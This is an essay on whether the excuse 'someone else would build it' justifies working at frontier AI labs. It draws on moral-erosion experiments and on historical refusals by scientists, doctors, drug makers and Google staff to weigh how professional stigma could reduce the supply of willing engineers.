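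The defender replied that murder is the wrong comparison, because the victim would otherwise live. If AI may well kill everyone anyway, he argued, a lab that lowers the chance is more like a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a dying patient. He would also welcome a third political party with better leaders in a country where the other two were bent on genocide. He doubted that the critic's rule worked for nuclear weapons, since it seemed to require a country to disarm alone. Glover had raised the same difficulty about rules in 1975. The critic accepted that unilateral disarmament might be right if a nuclear war could end humanity, and said a nuclear power should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

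As the critic pointed out, the surgeon example overlooks consent. Operating without the patient's consent is assault even if the odds are good, and nobody has asked the eight billion people whom the labs' work affects. The defender thought that governments often fail to express what people want, so a lack of public objection or approval doesn't prove much either way. He could also point to pandemic vaccination policies, which governments adopted even though they might have helped resistant strains spread.

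The critic thought people should follow rules like this one because they are bad at predicting the effects of breaking them, and because one person's breach makes it easier for others to break them too. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried might look back and regret particular deals, but the simplest way to avoid the disaster was never to touch customers' deposits. On this view, a founder with a clever argument for racing should distrust it, particularly if acting on it would also make him rich. The defender agreed that people make such mistakes, but thought that a rule made for ordinary life might fail in a situation this strange.

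The defender and the critic turned out to agree more than it had seemed. The defender said that a company would be highly reckless to continue if stopping would end the danger, so his case relied entirely on the claim that others would continue. The critic allowed that building a potential doomsday machine might be acceptable, or at least not clearly wrong, if the builder loudly told the public what it was doing and lobbied governments hard to shut down the whole industry. A third participant explained that this was a way of asking for consent. The defender called the position reasonable, and was happy to hold Anthropic to the standard of acting in ways that would leave everyone much better off if every lab did the same.

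By December 2026 no leading lab had met the critic's condition. Amodei wanted legal limits on speed but not a shutdown. Some employees came closer to meeting it, such as Swante Scholz at Google DeepMind, who backed the Sanders-Casar bill.

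## Do people behave worse when told someone else would do it?

Philosophers disagree about whether "someone else would do it" is a good excuse. Economists have studied whether people act more selfishly when they have that excuse. Their experiments usually offer people small sums to allow a real harm, and vary whether somebody else could cause it anyway.

### Mice and markets

This research began with a 2013 study in *Science* by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, which was not designed to isolate the effect of the "someone else would do it" excuse. Participants chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a mouse. Some chose alone. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 57 (46%) took the €10. Of the 36 sellers who bargained in pairs, 26 (72%) accepted €10 or less. In a third version,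 several buyers and sellers traded at once, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply, according to the study's abstract (reproduced by the animal-research nonprofit Faunalytics, 2015).

Either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing to trade, so neither could truthfully use the replacement excuse that it would die anyway.

Critics also found problems with the comparison. Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) points out that the instructions told people choosing alone that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" and then presented the decision as a choice between two trivia quizzes. The traders had no quizzes. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) even claims that the results support the opposite conclusion about markets.

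Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more serious flaw in the 2013 study. People who chose alone made one choice, but traders played ten rounds, and a seller counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling and his colleagues therefore tested the effects of the market and of repeated rounds separately. Their participants, students in Zurich, could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner or let the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

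| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a pair | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The increase from the top left to the bottom right reproduces the 2013 result almost exactly, but nearly all of it comes from the extra rounds. The small gap between the two ten-round figures is not statistically significant. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting anyone who lapsed even once in ten rounds. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, both ten-round figures fell to about 57%.

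This removes most of the evidence that bargaining in pairs makes people behave worse. It doesn't count against the replacement excuse, because in Zurich, too, either partner could save the donation by refusing.

### When one willing person is enough

Falk and Szech tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2017), a working paper that became a journal article by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020). They varied whether a participant was pivotal, meaning that the outcome depended on their choice. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, whatever the others did, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others were choosing.

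In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse. Those 124 match the comparison group of the 2013 study in both size and result, so they are probably the same people, and the two studies are not fully independent.

All the mice in the group version died, almost entirely because of the rule that they survived only if all eight members of a group refused the money. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone (54%), the chance of all eight refusing would have been only 0.54⁸, or 0.7%. The excuse that someone else would take the money anyway was also truer than most participants realised. With 58.6% taking the money, the chance that the other seven would all refuse was about 0.2%, but roughly three quarters of participants put it at 3.5% or more.

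Of the 17 participants who guessed that nobody else in their group had taken the money, and so thought their own choice mattered, only one took it. But about 18% of those who saw no chance of making a difference still turned down the €10. Like Williams's chemist, they seem to have followed a rule about their own conduct.

Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a charity. Each participant could keep €10 or give €15 to an organisation that helps children with cancer. In groups of eight, if one member kept the money, all eight donations were lost. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups that decided simultaneously and 72.1% in groups that decided one after another. When members decided in turn, almost nobody donated after learning that someone before them had kept the money. In a second round, after groups had learned that their donation was lost,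 the share who kept the money rose by another 12 to 14 percentage points. It hardly changed among people who decided alone.

To justify themselves, participants might have exaggerated how selfish others would be. Falk and Szech checked this by paying 87 outsiders to predict the results of the charity experiment, and the outsiders' predictions were very similar to the participants'.

A consequentialist would excuse anyone who took the money knowing that the mice would die anyway, as Kagan excuses his fully informed shopper. The experiment is also more like several companies that could each release a dangerous model than a line of job applicants. When an engineer turns down a job, the salary goes to the next candidate, but when a participant turned down the €10, the experimenters kept it.

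### When a norm forbids the act

Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both defended British arms exports by arguing that if Britain stopped supplying weapons, somebody else would step in (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, 2024). *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tests whether people use this argument to justify selfish actions, and whether that depends on what others think of the action.

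The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) compared people who knew that another participant could take the selfish action if they didn't with people who knew that nobody else could. It covered both actions that people generally condemn and actions on which there is no settled view. The paper reports that, where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could otherwise do so, but they did not use this excuse where a norm classed the action as immoral. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, a 2015 seminar talk apparently about the same project, Bartling said that people facing a clear norm behaved as if only their own conduct counted.

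A small extension of Falk and Szech's model shows why a norm could have this effect. Suppose someone takes the money if:

m > q × c + s

Here m is what the money is worth to them, c is how much they mind the harm, and q is the chance that refusing would prevent it. For a job, q is the chance that the lab fails to fill the post. The term s is how much they mind doing a forbidden thing themselves, including their concern about what other people would think. The excuse that someone else would do it lowers only q.

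Suppose m is 10 and c is 20 (invented numbers). Without a norm, s is zero, so a person who is certain to be pivotal refuses, because 20 is more than 10. If somebody else would do it nine times out of ten, c counts for only 2 and the person accepts. Now suppose a norm raises s to 12. The total weighed against the money is 32 for the pivotal person and 14 for the replaceable one, so both refuse. With a weaker norm, where s is 5, the pivotal person still refuses, but the replaceable one accepts because the total is only 7. So if s is greater than m, a person refuses however likely it is that somebody else would do it.

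These experiments therefore matter for professional stigma, the shared disapproval within a profession that deters people from a kind of work. Telling an engineer that AI is dangerous raises c, but an engineer who believes many others would take the job can discount most of that increase. Disapproval of people who build dangerous AI raises s, which doesn't depend on how many others would take the job. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, "someone else will build it" would be much less persuasive in a profession that agreed such work was wrong, even if the claim were true.

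AI researchers have no such agreement. Even the experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether to take capabilities jobs. So frontier AI is much closer to the situations without a norm, where people did behave worse when they had the excuse that someone else would do it.

The evidence is weaker than the working paper suggested. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse. It is also hard to isolate a norm's effect, because an action that everyone condemns will usually differ from a disputed one in other ways, such as how much harm it does. And failing to detect an effect of the excuse where a norm exists doesn't prove that there is none, especially if the people who still act selfishly there would do so with or without it.

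### A norm that people recognised and broke

The main evidence on the other side comes from Ziegler and colleagues. They thought earlier experiments had understated the excuse's effect because each person could trade only one unit, so in every pair of active traders at least one was pivotal. In their own markets, each trade cancelled part of a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines, which participants knew was wrong by common standards. Of 1,022 people asked about taking €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, 841 rated it socially inappropriate.

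In one market each participant could trade one unit, and in a scaled-up version each could trade three. In both, a trader who stayed out reduced the total traded. In the third market any trader could supply everybody, so staying out made no difference to the total. In the first two markets, 16% and 32% of participants, respectively, tried to make the worst trades, which brought tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. In the third, 83% did, and the total volume was about what one would expect from people who cared nothing about the vaccines.

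The 83% suggests that a few ruthless traders did not produce that volume by themselves. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming groups of people who had similar, middling moral preferences and knew that the others were like them. Trading was just as heavy in these groups. The researchers also gave some participants selected information from earlier sessions, and participants who were led to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between beliefs and behaviour, because the experimenters changed the beliefs.

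Participants found trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the norm still held when they broke it. This can be reconciled with Bartling and Özdemir because s in the formula measures how much breaking a norm bothers people, and they can sincerely call an action wrong while feeling almost no discomfort when they do it. If tiny gains tempted 83% of traders, s must have been close to zero for most of them. The Zurich students show the same gap between judgment and behaviour. Of 62 who rated the choice separately, 61 expected others to condemn taking 20 francs at the expense of the leprosy patient. Yet 62% of those who decided alone, in a single round, would have taken 20 francs or less.

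A profession that only says in surveys that some work is wrong may therefore change little. Ziegler and colleagues cite a large experiment with non-students in which traders often punished immoral trading when given the chance. Punishment would raise s, but private disapproval may not.

### Hearing the sentence

In all these experiments, the rules determined whether someone else could step in. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the effect of only telling people that someone else might. In a survey experiment with 2,369 people, representative of the German population, respondents chose between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that took the same time. Some respondents read that the flight would take place anyway and that if they didn't take it, "someone else might".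 Others received only neutral information, or none.

The researchers carried out one choice for a randomly selected fifth of respondents. Respondents received the €25 saving if that choice was the flight, while choosing the train triggered a donation that cut emissions by 156 kg of carbon dioxide, the difference between the two trips. Nobody else's behaviour could affect that donation, so the excuse had no bearing on the choice's real consequences.

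In the preliminary results, respondents who read it still made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also thought selfish choices were more common and more acceptable to others, and demanded less money to give up the greener option. If these results hold up, the excuse can weaken the norms that might have kept it in check, which in the formula means it lowers s as well as q.

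Respondents who read a different excuse, that the seat might stay empty or the apples might go to waste, behaved even more selfishly than those who read that someone else might buy them. Refuting the replacement argument may therefore not change behaviour, because people may move to another justification.

These findings come from a February 2025 draft, and a doctoral dissertation, Holzmann (2026), complicates them. In an experiment that also included a vote on a carbon price, total harm rose, but the pattern fitted people actually replacing one another better than people acting on a belief that they would be replaced. Support for the carbon price fell only when the revenue would go into the general state budget, and then by five percentage points. Harm can apparently rise because people are in fact replaced, whether or not anyone uses that as an excuse.

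### From €10 to a career

None of these experiments involved AI engineers, and the sums were tiny compared with a lab salary. These differences could bias the results in either direction. A large salary tempts people more than €10 does, but someone choosing a career also has months to think and may believe that far more than a mouse's life is at stake. The experiments are good evidence that the excuse can change behaviour, but they can't show how many engineers would turn down a lab job if they stopped believing it.

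Most participants were students, though the German survey suggests that the effect isn't confined to them. Selection is a bigger problem. Ziegler and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which morally questionable tasks came to pay more and attracted particular kinds of people. If the same happens in AI, some people who accept lab jobs never had strong moral qualms and need no excuse. The excuse that someone else would do the work would matter mainly to those who hesitate, and we can learn little about them from an average over a whole sample.

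The experiments are probably a poor guide to the effects of stigma because the choices were private. Falk and Szech paid participants in sealed envelopes so that nobody could tell who had chosen to kill a mouse. A job at OpenAI or Anthropic appears on a CV, and friends and colleagues can approve or disapprove of it for years. Public disapproval might restrain people more than the private norms in these studies did, while admiration for a prestigious job would encourage them to take it.

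The harm was also certain and the same for everyone, since the experimenters told participants exactly what would happen. Engineers disagree about whether frontier AI will do harm, and many think their work will do good. They also don't know how likely a lab would be to hire someone else in their place, while a participant in a group of eight could work out that refusing was very unlikely to change the outcome.

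A closer test would use students who are about to apply for jobs. Researchers could show a random half of a machine-learning class how many qualified people apply for each post at a frontier lab, then compare how many in each half apply. They could also ask the students beforehand whether they expect their classmates to disapprove, to see whether the excuse works mainly on those who don't. Nobody seems to have run such a study.

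## What happened when scientists and engineers refused before?

Some scientists, doctors and companies have turned down work they objected to when much more than €10 was at stake. These cases have no control groups, but they show who took over the work and how quickly.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in January 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explained that he worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one first. In March 1944, over dinner, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its project, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed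 for Britain on Christmas Eve.

The first atomic test took place less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it. He had been measuring gamma rays from nuclear fission, in a project that employed more than 100,000 people. The hardest remaining problem was how to compress plutonium evenly with explosives, which he said was not his field.

His resignation couldn't influence his colleagues either, because they didn't know the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusation, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

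Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, gives their reasons for staying. The most common was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He adds that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He doesn't mention anyone staying because someone else would have done the job, though he was relying on his memory of conversations, some of them held long after the war.

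Rotblat gave up weapons work for medical physics and helped to organise scientists against nuclear weapons. He and the philosopher Bertrand Russell helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash's private discussions probably helped to prepare later arms-control treaties, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the governments that negotiated the treaties. Several Manhattan Project scientists who had stayed until the end also joined Pugwash, so scientists didn't have to leave the project early to do this work.

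### Hans Bethe changes his mind

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, opposed the hydrogen bomb and, after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, advised against a crash programme to build one. When President Truman ordered the programme anyway, Bethe wrote in *Scientific American* that the most important question was the moral one, but within months he was working on the weapon.

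Bethe gave different reasons at different times for working on the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, its former adviser, could be trusted with secrets. Bethe testified there that he had mainly hoped to prove the bomb was impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). After Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, he felt that the United States should have the weapon first.

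Bethe later added a replaceability argument. *In Memoriam*, by Garwin and von Hippel, quotes him as saying, "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". He said he had also thought he might be a force for disarmament if he stayed around Los Alamos. This had seemed logical to him, but he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". The encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* traces the remark to a 1968 magazine article, about 17 years after the decision. Bethe had good reason to stress the Soviet threat as a witness at a security hearing, and to stress disarmament as a critic of the arms race, so neither explanation settles what his motives were at the time.

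It's unclear how much Bethe's refusal would have delayed the hydrogen bomb. He testified that extra people could not have sped up the work in 1950, because nobody had a sound idea to work on. This is plausible, though he had a motive to say it, since he was defending Oppenheimer against the charge of holding up the project. If he was right, a physicist who refused in 1950 barely slowed the project. Once Teller and Ulam had their idea, Bethe led the theoretical group that did the extensive calculations it required. The United States tested the design in November 1952. Another physicist could probably have led the group, though the work might have gone more slowly.

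The Soviet Union would probably have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever Bethe did. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, note that the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov show his government would never have considered an agreement to stop. Bethe could not have known that. In 1954 he still called the bomb a calamity and thought the Americans should have explored an agreement first.

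He did become a force for disarmament. He advised President Eisenhower from 1957, chaired a committee on whether the United States could verify a ban on nuclear tests, and helped turn Congress against a missile-defence system before the 1972 treaty limited such systems. This is unusually good evidence that insiders can influence policy. However, he did most of this as a Cornell professor who advised the government, not as a weapons designer. The 1963 test ban also still allowed underground tests, and the accounts of his influence come from his friends and collaborators.

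In 1995, Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop work on nuclear weapons, arguing that individuals could still influence events by "withholding their skills". This doesn't mean he had changed his 1951 view, because by then the Cold War was over and the United States was dismantling weapons.

### Thousands of physicists refuse Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics. Two years later its managers began to recruit university scientists. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by pledging "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

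By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge against Star Wars research, according to Physics Today. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* cites an organiser's figure that 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. At Princeton the share was about three quarters, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. The total later reached nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates, according to *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* by Kogut, one of the organisers.

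The programme had no trouble finding other scientists. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. If 1,000 applicants had withdrawn, the office would still have had 2,000 proposals for 300 grants. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell student who helped to organise the pledge, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. The programme's chief scientist, who was hardly neutral, said that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. Many signers would never have applied for the money, so their refusal did not reduce the number of applicants.

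The organisers were mainly trying to withhold the appearance of scientific support. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, the signers argued that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" while its managers were seeking prestigious institutions to win support in Congress. Physics Today reported that David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, worried that Congress would see every application for funding as a scientific endorsement. A contractor in California could have done a Princeton physicist's calculations, but hiring that contractor would not have given the impression that Princeton's physicists supported the programme.

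Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. Congress did cut the SDI budget, but the cuts began before the organisers announced these totals. For 1986 the White House asked for $3.7 billion, which the Senate reduced to $3 billion (a 19% cut) and a House panel to $2.5 billion (32%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits 'Star Wars,' Pentagon Says*. For 1987 Congress cut a request of $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, a 27% cut that falls between the two earlier figures. Scribner, writing in 1987, attributed the cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger at how the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty. Even after the cuts, the 1987 budget was two and a half times the $1.4 billion of 1985.

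The pledge may have damaged SDI's credibility, but detailed technical criticism by Bethe and others also damaged it, and nobody can separate the two effects. Some people who disliked SDI also criticised the pledge. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining research or putting pressure on colleagues. The government continued the research under a new name in 1993 and began to deploy interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

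### Doctors and executions

In 1980, the American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors for the first time to stay out of executions, according to American Medical News (2004). The AMA's *Capital Punishment* (2022) allows a doctor to hold any opinion about the death penalty but forbids taking part in an execution, which includes helping someone else cause the death. The American College of Correctional Physicians' *Non-Participation in Executions* also bars its members, who are prison doctors, from any involvement.

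Executions continued after the AMA adopted its rule. The AMA can expel a member but can't take away a licence, and many doctors don't belong to it. *Lethal Injection and Physicians* acknowledges that some doctors have taken part and defend doing so as a way to prevent needless pain. States also used paramedics, nurses and prison staff to insert the needles. Of the 191 executions in the United States between 2001 and late 2004, 189 were by lethal injection, the method that most resembles a medical procedure.

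The doctors' refusal had a large effect in California. In February 2006 Judge Jeremy Fogel ordered the state either to change its execution drugs or to have a qualified person make sure that a prisoner, Michael Morales, was unconscious before the painful ones took effect. In a statement that DOTmed published, the AMA objected that the judge had disregarded doctors' ethical obligations. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend, then withdrew hours before the execution after learning they might have to intervene. The state called off the execution and has not carried out any since. The delay began with the anaesthesiologists' withdrawal, but long court battles and a moratorium that the governor declared in 2019 explain much of why it continued.

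Their refusal had this effect because a judge had made somebody with their skills necessary, which other courts did not do. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's injection procedure, and its leading opinion rejected the argument that an anaesthesiologist should monitor the prisoner. State law and the profession's own guidelines both prohibited that, so the justices treated the demand as an argument against the whole procedure, and the profession's ban became a reason to let states continue executions without doctors.

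### Drug makers refuse to supply

Drug companies disrupted executions more widely. For decades most states had used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental in lethal injections, and by 2010 Hospira was its only American manufacturer. Hospira planned to make the drug in Italy, where the authorities demanded a guarantee that none would be used in executions. The company said it could not promise that, and stopped making thiopental in January 2011. The European Union restricted exports of the drug later that year.

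Oklahoma had already found a substitute, pentobarbital, and other states followed. Then its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, told distributors not to sell it to prisons. Some states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to hide the pharmacies' names. Others tried midazolam, a sedative that doctors do not normally use alone for surgery. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its controls, which closed the last open-market source of approved drugs for lethal injection.

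These refusals cost states money and delayed executions for years. The Guardian reported in 2021 that Arizona had spent $1.5 million on pentobarbital. South Carolina executed nobody for 13 years. It resumed in 2024, after a law protecting its suppliers' identity helped it obtain the drug. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that drug companies would stop selling the state medicines for its patients if it used their products in executions.

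Across the country, executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016, but rose above 40 in 2025. The companies' refusals don't explain the whole fall, because executions had been declining since 1999, when there were 98, and juries were also passing fewer death sentences. The refusals probably delayed many executions and prevented some, but did not end the practice.

The refusals also made some executions worse. In 2014 Arizona, which could no longer get pentobarbital, took nearly two hours and 15 doses of a midazolam combination to kill Joseph Wood. Alabama began to suffocate prisoners with nitrogen in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. A supplier who had stayed in the market to keep executions humane could argue that these replacements were predictable. Opponents of the death penalty can answer that many prisoners are alive because states had to look for substitutes. Both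 claims are true, and which matters more depends on how one weighs the deaths prevented against the added suffering.

### Google and Project Maven

Google began work on Project Maven in 2017, using AI to identify objects in the Pentagon's drone footage. Gizmodo (2018) reported that after staff learned of the project, nearly 4,000 signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and refuse future military work. That was roughly one employee in twenty. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports that about a dozen resigned and more than 90 academics backed the protest in an open letter.

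Google executives told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew its military AI contract when it ended in March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). Days later Google published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons.

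The Pentagon had other companies to turn to when Google left Project Maven. Other technology giants had also wanted the contract, according to The Intercept (2019). The data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and Microsoft and Amazon won subcontracts. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, but nobody outside the Pentagon has shown that it did.

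It had more effect on Google. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. But in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge, and in spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and the number later rose to about 1,000. Google has roughly twice as many staff as in 2018, and the share who signed fell from about 5% to about 0.5%.

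Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and weak organisation for the staff's loss of influence. She says Google also learned from 2018, closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted terms like those Anthropic refused. But the staff won in 2018 even though rivals wanted the work, so rivals alone can't explain why they lost in 2026. Google's managers probably feared losing engineers less than they had eight years earlier.

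### What made refusal effective

| Refusal | Time before others did the work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | No visible gap | The project had many other physicists |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | No visible gap | The office had ten proposals for every grant |
| Anaesthesiologists in California, 2006 | No execution in the state since | A judge had required their skills |
| Drug makers, from 2011 | No gap in Oklahoma, 13 years in South Carolina | Few companies made the drugs, but states differed in how fast they found substitutes |
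| Google staff, 2018 | A few months at most | Rivals wanted the contract |

The number of possible suppliers explains most of the differences. A refusal by three or four drug companies disrupted executions in dozens of states, while SDI still received plenty of proposals after thousands of physicists refused to take part. In AI, the closest parallel to the drug makers is ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. An ordinary engineer competing with hundreds of others for a job is more like the SDI signers.

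A specialised skill makes a refusal more effective only when the work needs that skill. States could execute prisoners without an anaesthesiologist unless a judge required one, and extra physicists were of little use to the hydrogen bomb project until Teller and Ulam had their idea. So the effect of a researcher's refusal depends on whether the lab is short of their skills at the time.

Public refusal can work even when every job can be filled. Google's managers gave up a contract they had the staff to carry out, because the protest was embarrassing and they feared more resignations. Rotblat kept silent when he left Los Alamos, so his refusal could not work this way. But a public protest needs an audience that cares, and the Pentagon did not need Google's reputation in 2018 as much as SDI's managers thought they needed Princeton's.

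Refusal lasts longer when an organised profession backs it. The AMA's rule against doctors taking part in executions is more than 45 years old, while Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven, and its managers could delete it without asking the staff. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology went further than the AMA and warned that it could withdraw certification from members who took part in lethal injections. This put doctors' careers at risk even if they supported executions. AI engineers have no licence, no shared code of conduct and no professional body that could impose a similar penalty.

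These comparisons rest on a handful of cases that people remember for particular reasons. Rotblat is famous partly because he won a Nobel Prize. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build its own bomb. That leaves out people who never joined, such as Lise Meitner, a physicist who had helped to explain nuclear fission and turned down an invitation to work on the bomb. There may be no record of others who declined quietly, or who refused, achieved nothing and went back to work.

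The participants also had reasons to overstate or understate the effects of refusal. Science for the People (1988), an activist magazine, ran an article under the line "How scientists are stopping SDI", while the SDI office had insisted that the boycott would have no effect. Successful refusals can be the hardest to see, because a manager who expects trouble may never propose the project. Google's decision not to bid for the cloud contract became public only because the company announced it.

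## How do these arguments weaken refusal and professional stigma?

No professional body can discipline AI engineers, so any stigma attached to frontier work has to come from people they know. An engineer might lose a friendship, or a reference from a former supervisor.

Stigma depends on some people refusing, because a profession in which everyone would take the job can hardly claim to disapprove of it. Colleagues also have to notice the refusal and know the reason for it, and when Rotblat left Los Alamos, his colleagues didn't know why. Enough people also have to believe that refusing makes a difference. Otherwise it seems to be a private scruple, and nobody thinks worse of those who take the job.

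Lab staff often leave in ways that make a shared norm hard to see. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York Magazine's October interviews with eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They left in different years. Some feared AI would escape control, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. A company may also require departing staff to promise not to criticise it if they want to keep shares they have already earned. Colleagues who watched all eight leave would find it hard to say what exactly the profession disapproves of.

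### Useless, irresponsible or naive

The arguments for joining mostly weaken the belief that refusing makes a difference. If an equally good engineer would take the job, a refusal looks useless. Colleagues may admire the person who refused, but they can't point to any harm done by the person who accepted, so they have little reason to criticize that person.

The claim that a replacement would be less careful goes further, because it can shift disapproval from people who join to people who refuse. On this view, if the next candidate would cut corners, the person who refused cared more about avoiding complicity than about everyone's safety, and the person who took the job acted responsibly. A worried engineer in a profession that believed this would lose respect by staying away.

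If advanced AI is inevitable, refusing to help build it looks naive because the refusal won't prevent it. Colleagues then feel sorry for the person who refused, or find them a little tiresome.

These arguments also discourage criticism. An engineer who half believes that the work will happen anyway will feel awkward criticising a friend for doing it, so the friend never hears it. This fits the German survey experiment, in which people who read the excuse thought others were more accepting of selfish choices.

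### A pool that can shrink

The main reply is that "someone else would take the job" assumes a supply of willing substitutes, and stigma works by reducing that supply. Suppose a lab has 400 good applicants for 50 posts. If any one of them refuses, the lab still fills every post, so each can truthfully say that someone else would take the job. But the claim fails for the group, because if 351 refuse, one post stays empty, and each further refusal leaves another empty.

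The lab would suffer well before that point. If it ranks its applicants and a share f of them refuse, spread evenly through the ranking, it has to go down to about rank 50 / (1 − f) to fill 50 posts.

| Share of applicants who refuse | How far down the list the lab must go |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 250 |
| 87.5% | 400, the end of the list |
| 95% | It hires the 20 who remain and leaves 30 posts empty |

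Stigma can also make each refusal count for more, because an engineer is harder to replace when other engineers disapprove of the work. Ordinarily, a refusal raises pay slightly, which draws in somebody from outside the field. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 3, one refusal removes a quarter of a job. If disapproval made outsiders much less willing to move for money, and the elasticity of supply fell to 0.5, one refusal would remove two thirds of a job.

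Wiblin thinks companies are scared that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder too.

### Where the reply fails

The pool of willing recruits may be too large for refusal or stigma to shrink much. Thousands of physicists pledged to refuse Star Wars missile-defence money, but the programme still had ten proposals for every grant. Disapproval among people who attend AI conferences will do little to deter a physicist or trader who has never been to one, and labs can pay enough to attract both.

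Stigma may also deter the wrong people. Suppose 100 of the 400 applicants are careful, and disapproval deters only them. The lab still fills all 50 posts, but none of the people it hires are careful, whereas about 12 would have been without the stigma. People who argue that refusing leaves the jobs to less careful engineers fear this outcome, and a weak stigma could well produce it. To reduce the amount of work, disapproval has to deter engineers who aren't worried about extinction but do care what their colleagues think. The American Board of Anesthesiology's threat to doctors' certification worked this way.

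Labs in other countries also limit what refusal and stigma can achieve. An engineer in Hangzhou has little reason to care what people in San Francisco think of frontier work. If American engineers refused en masse, they would probably delay frontier AI by only about seven months, which is how far Chinese labs trail.

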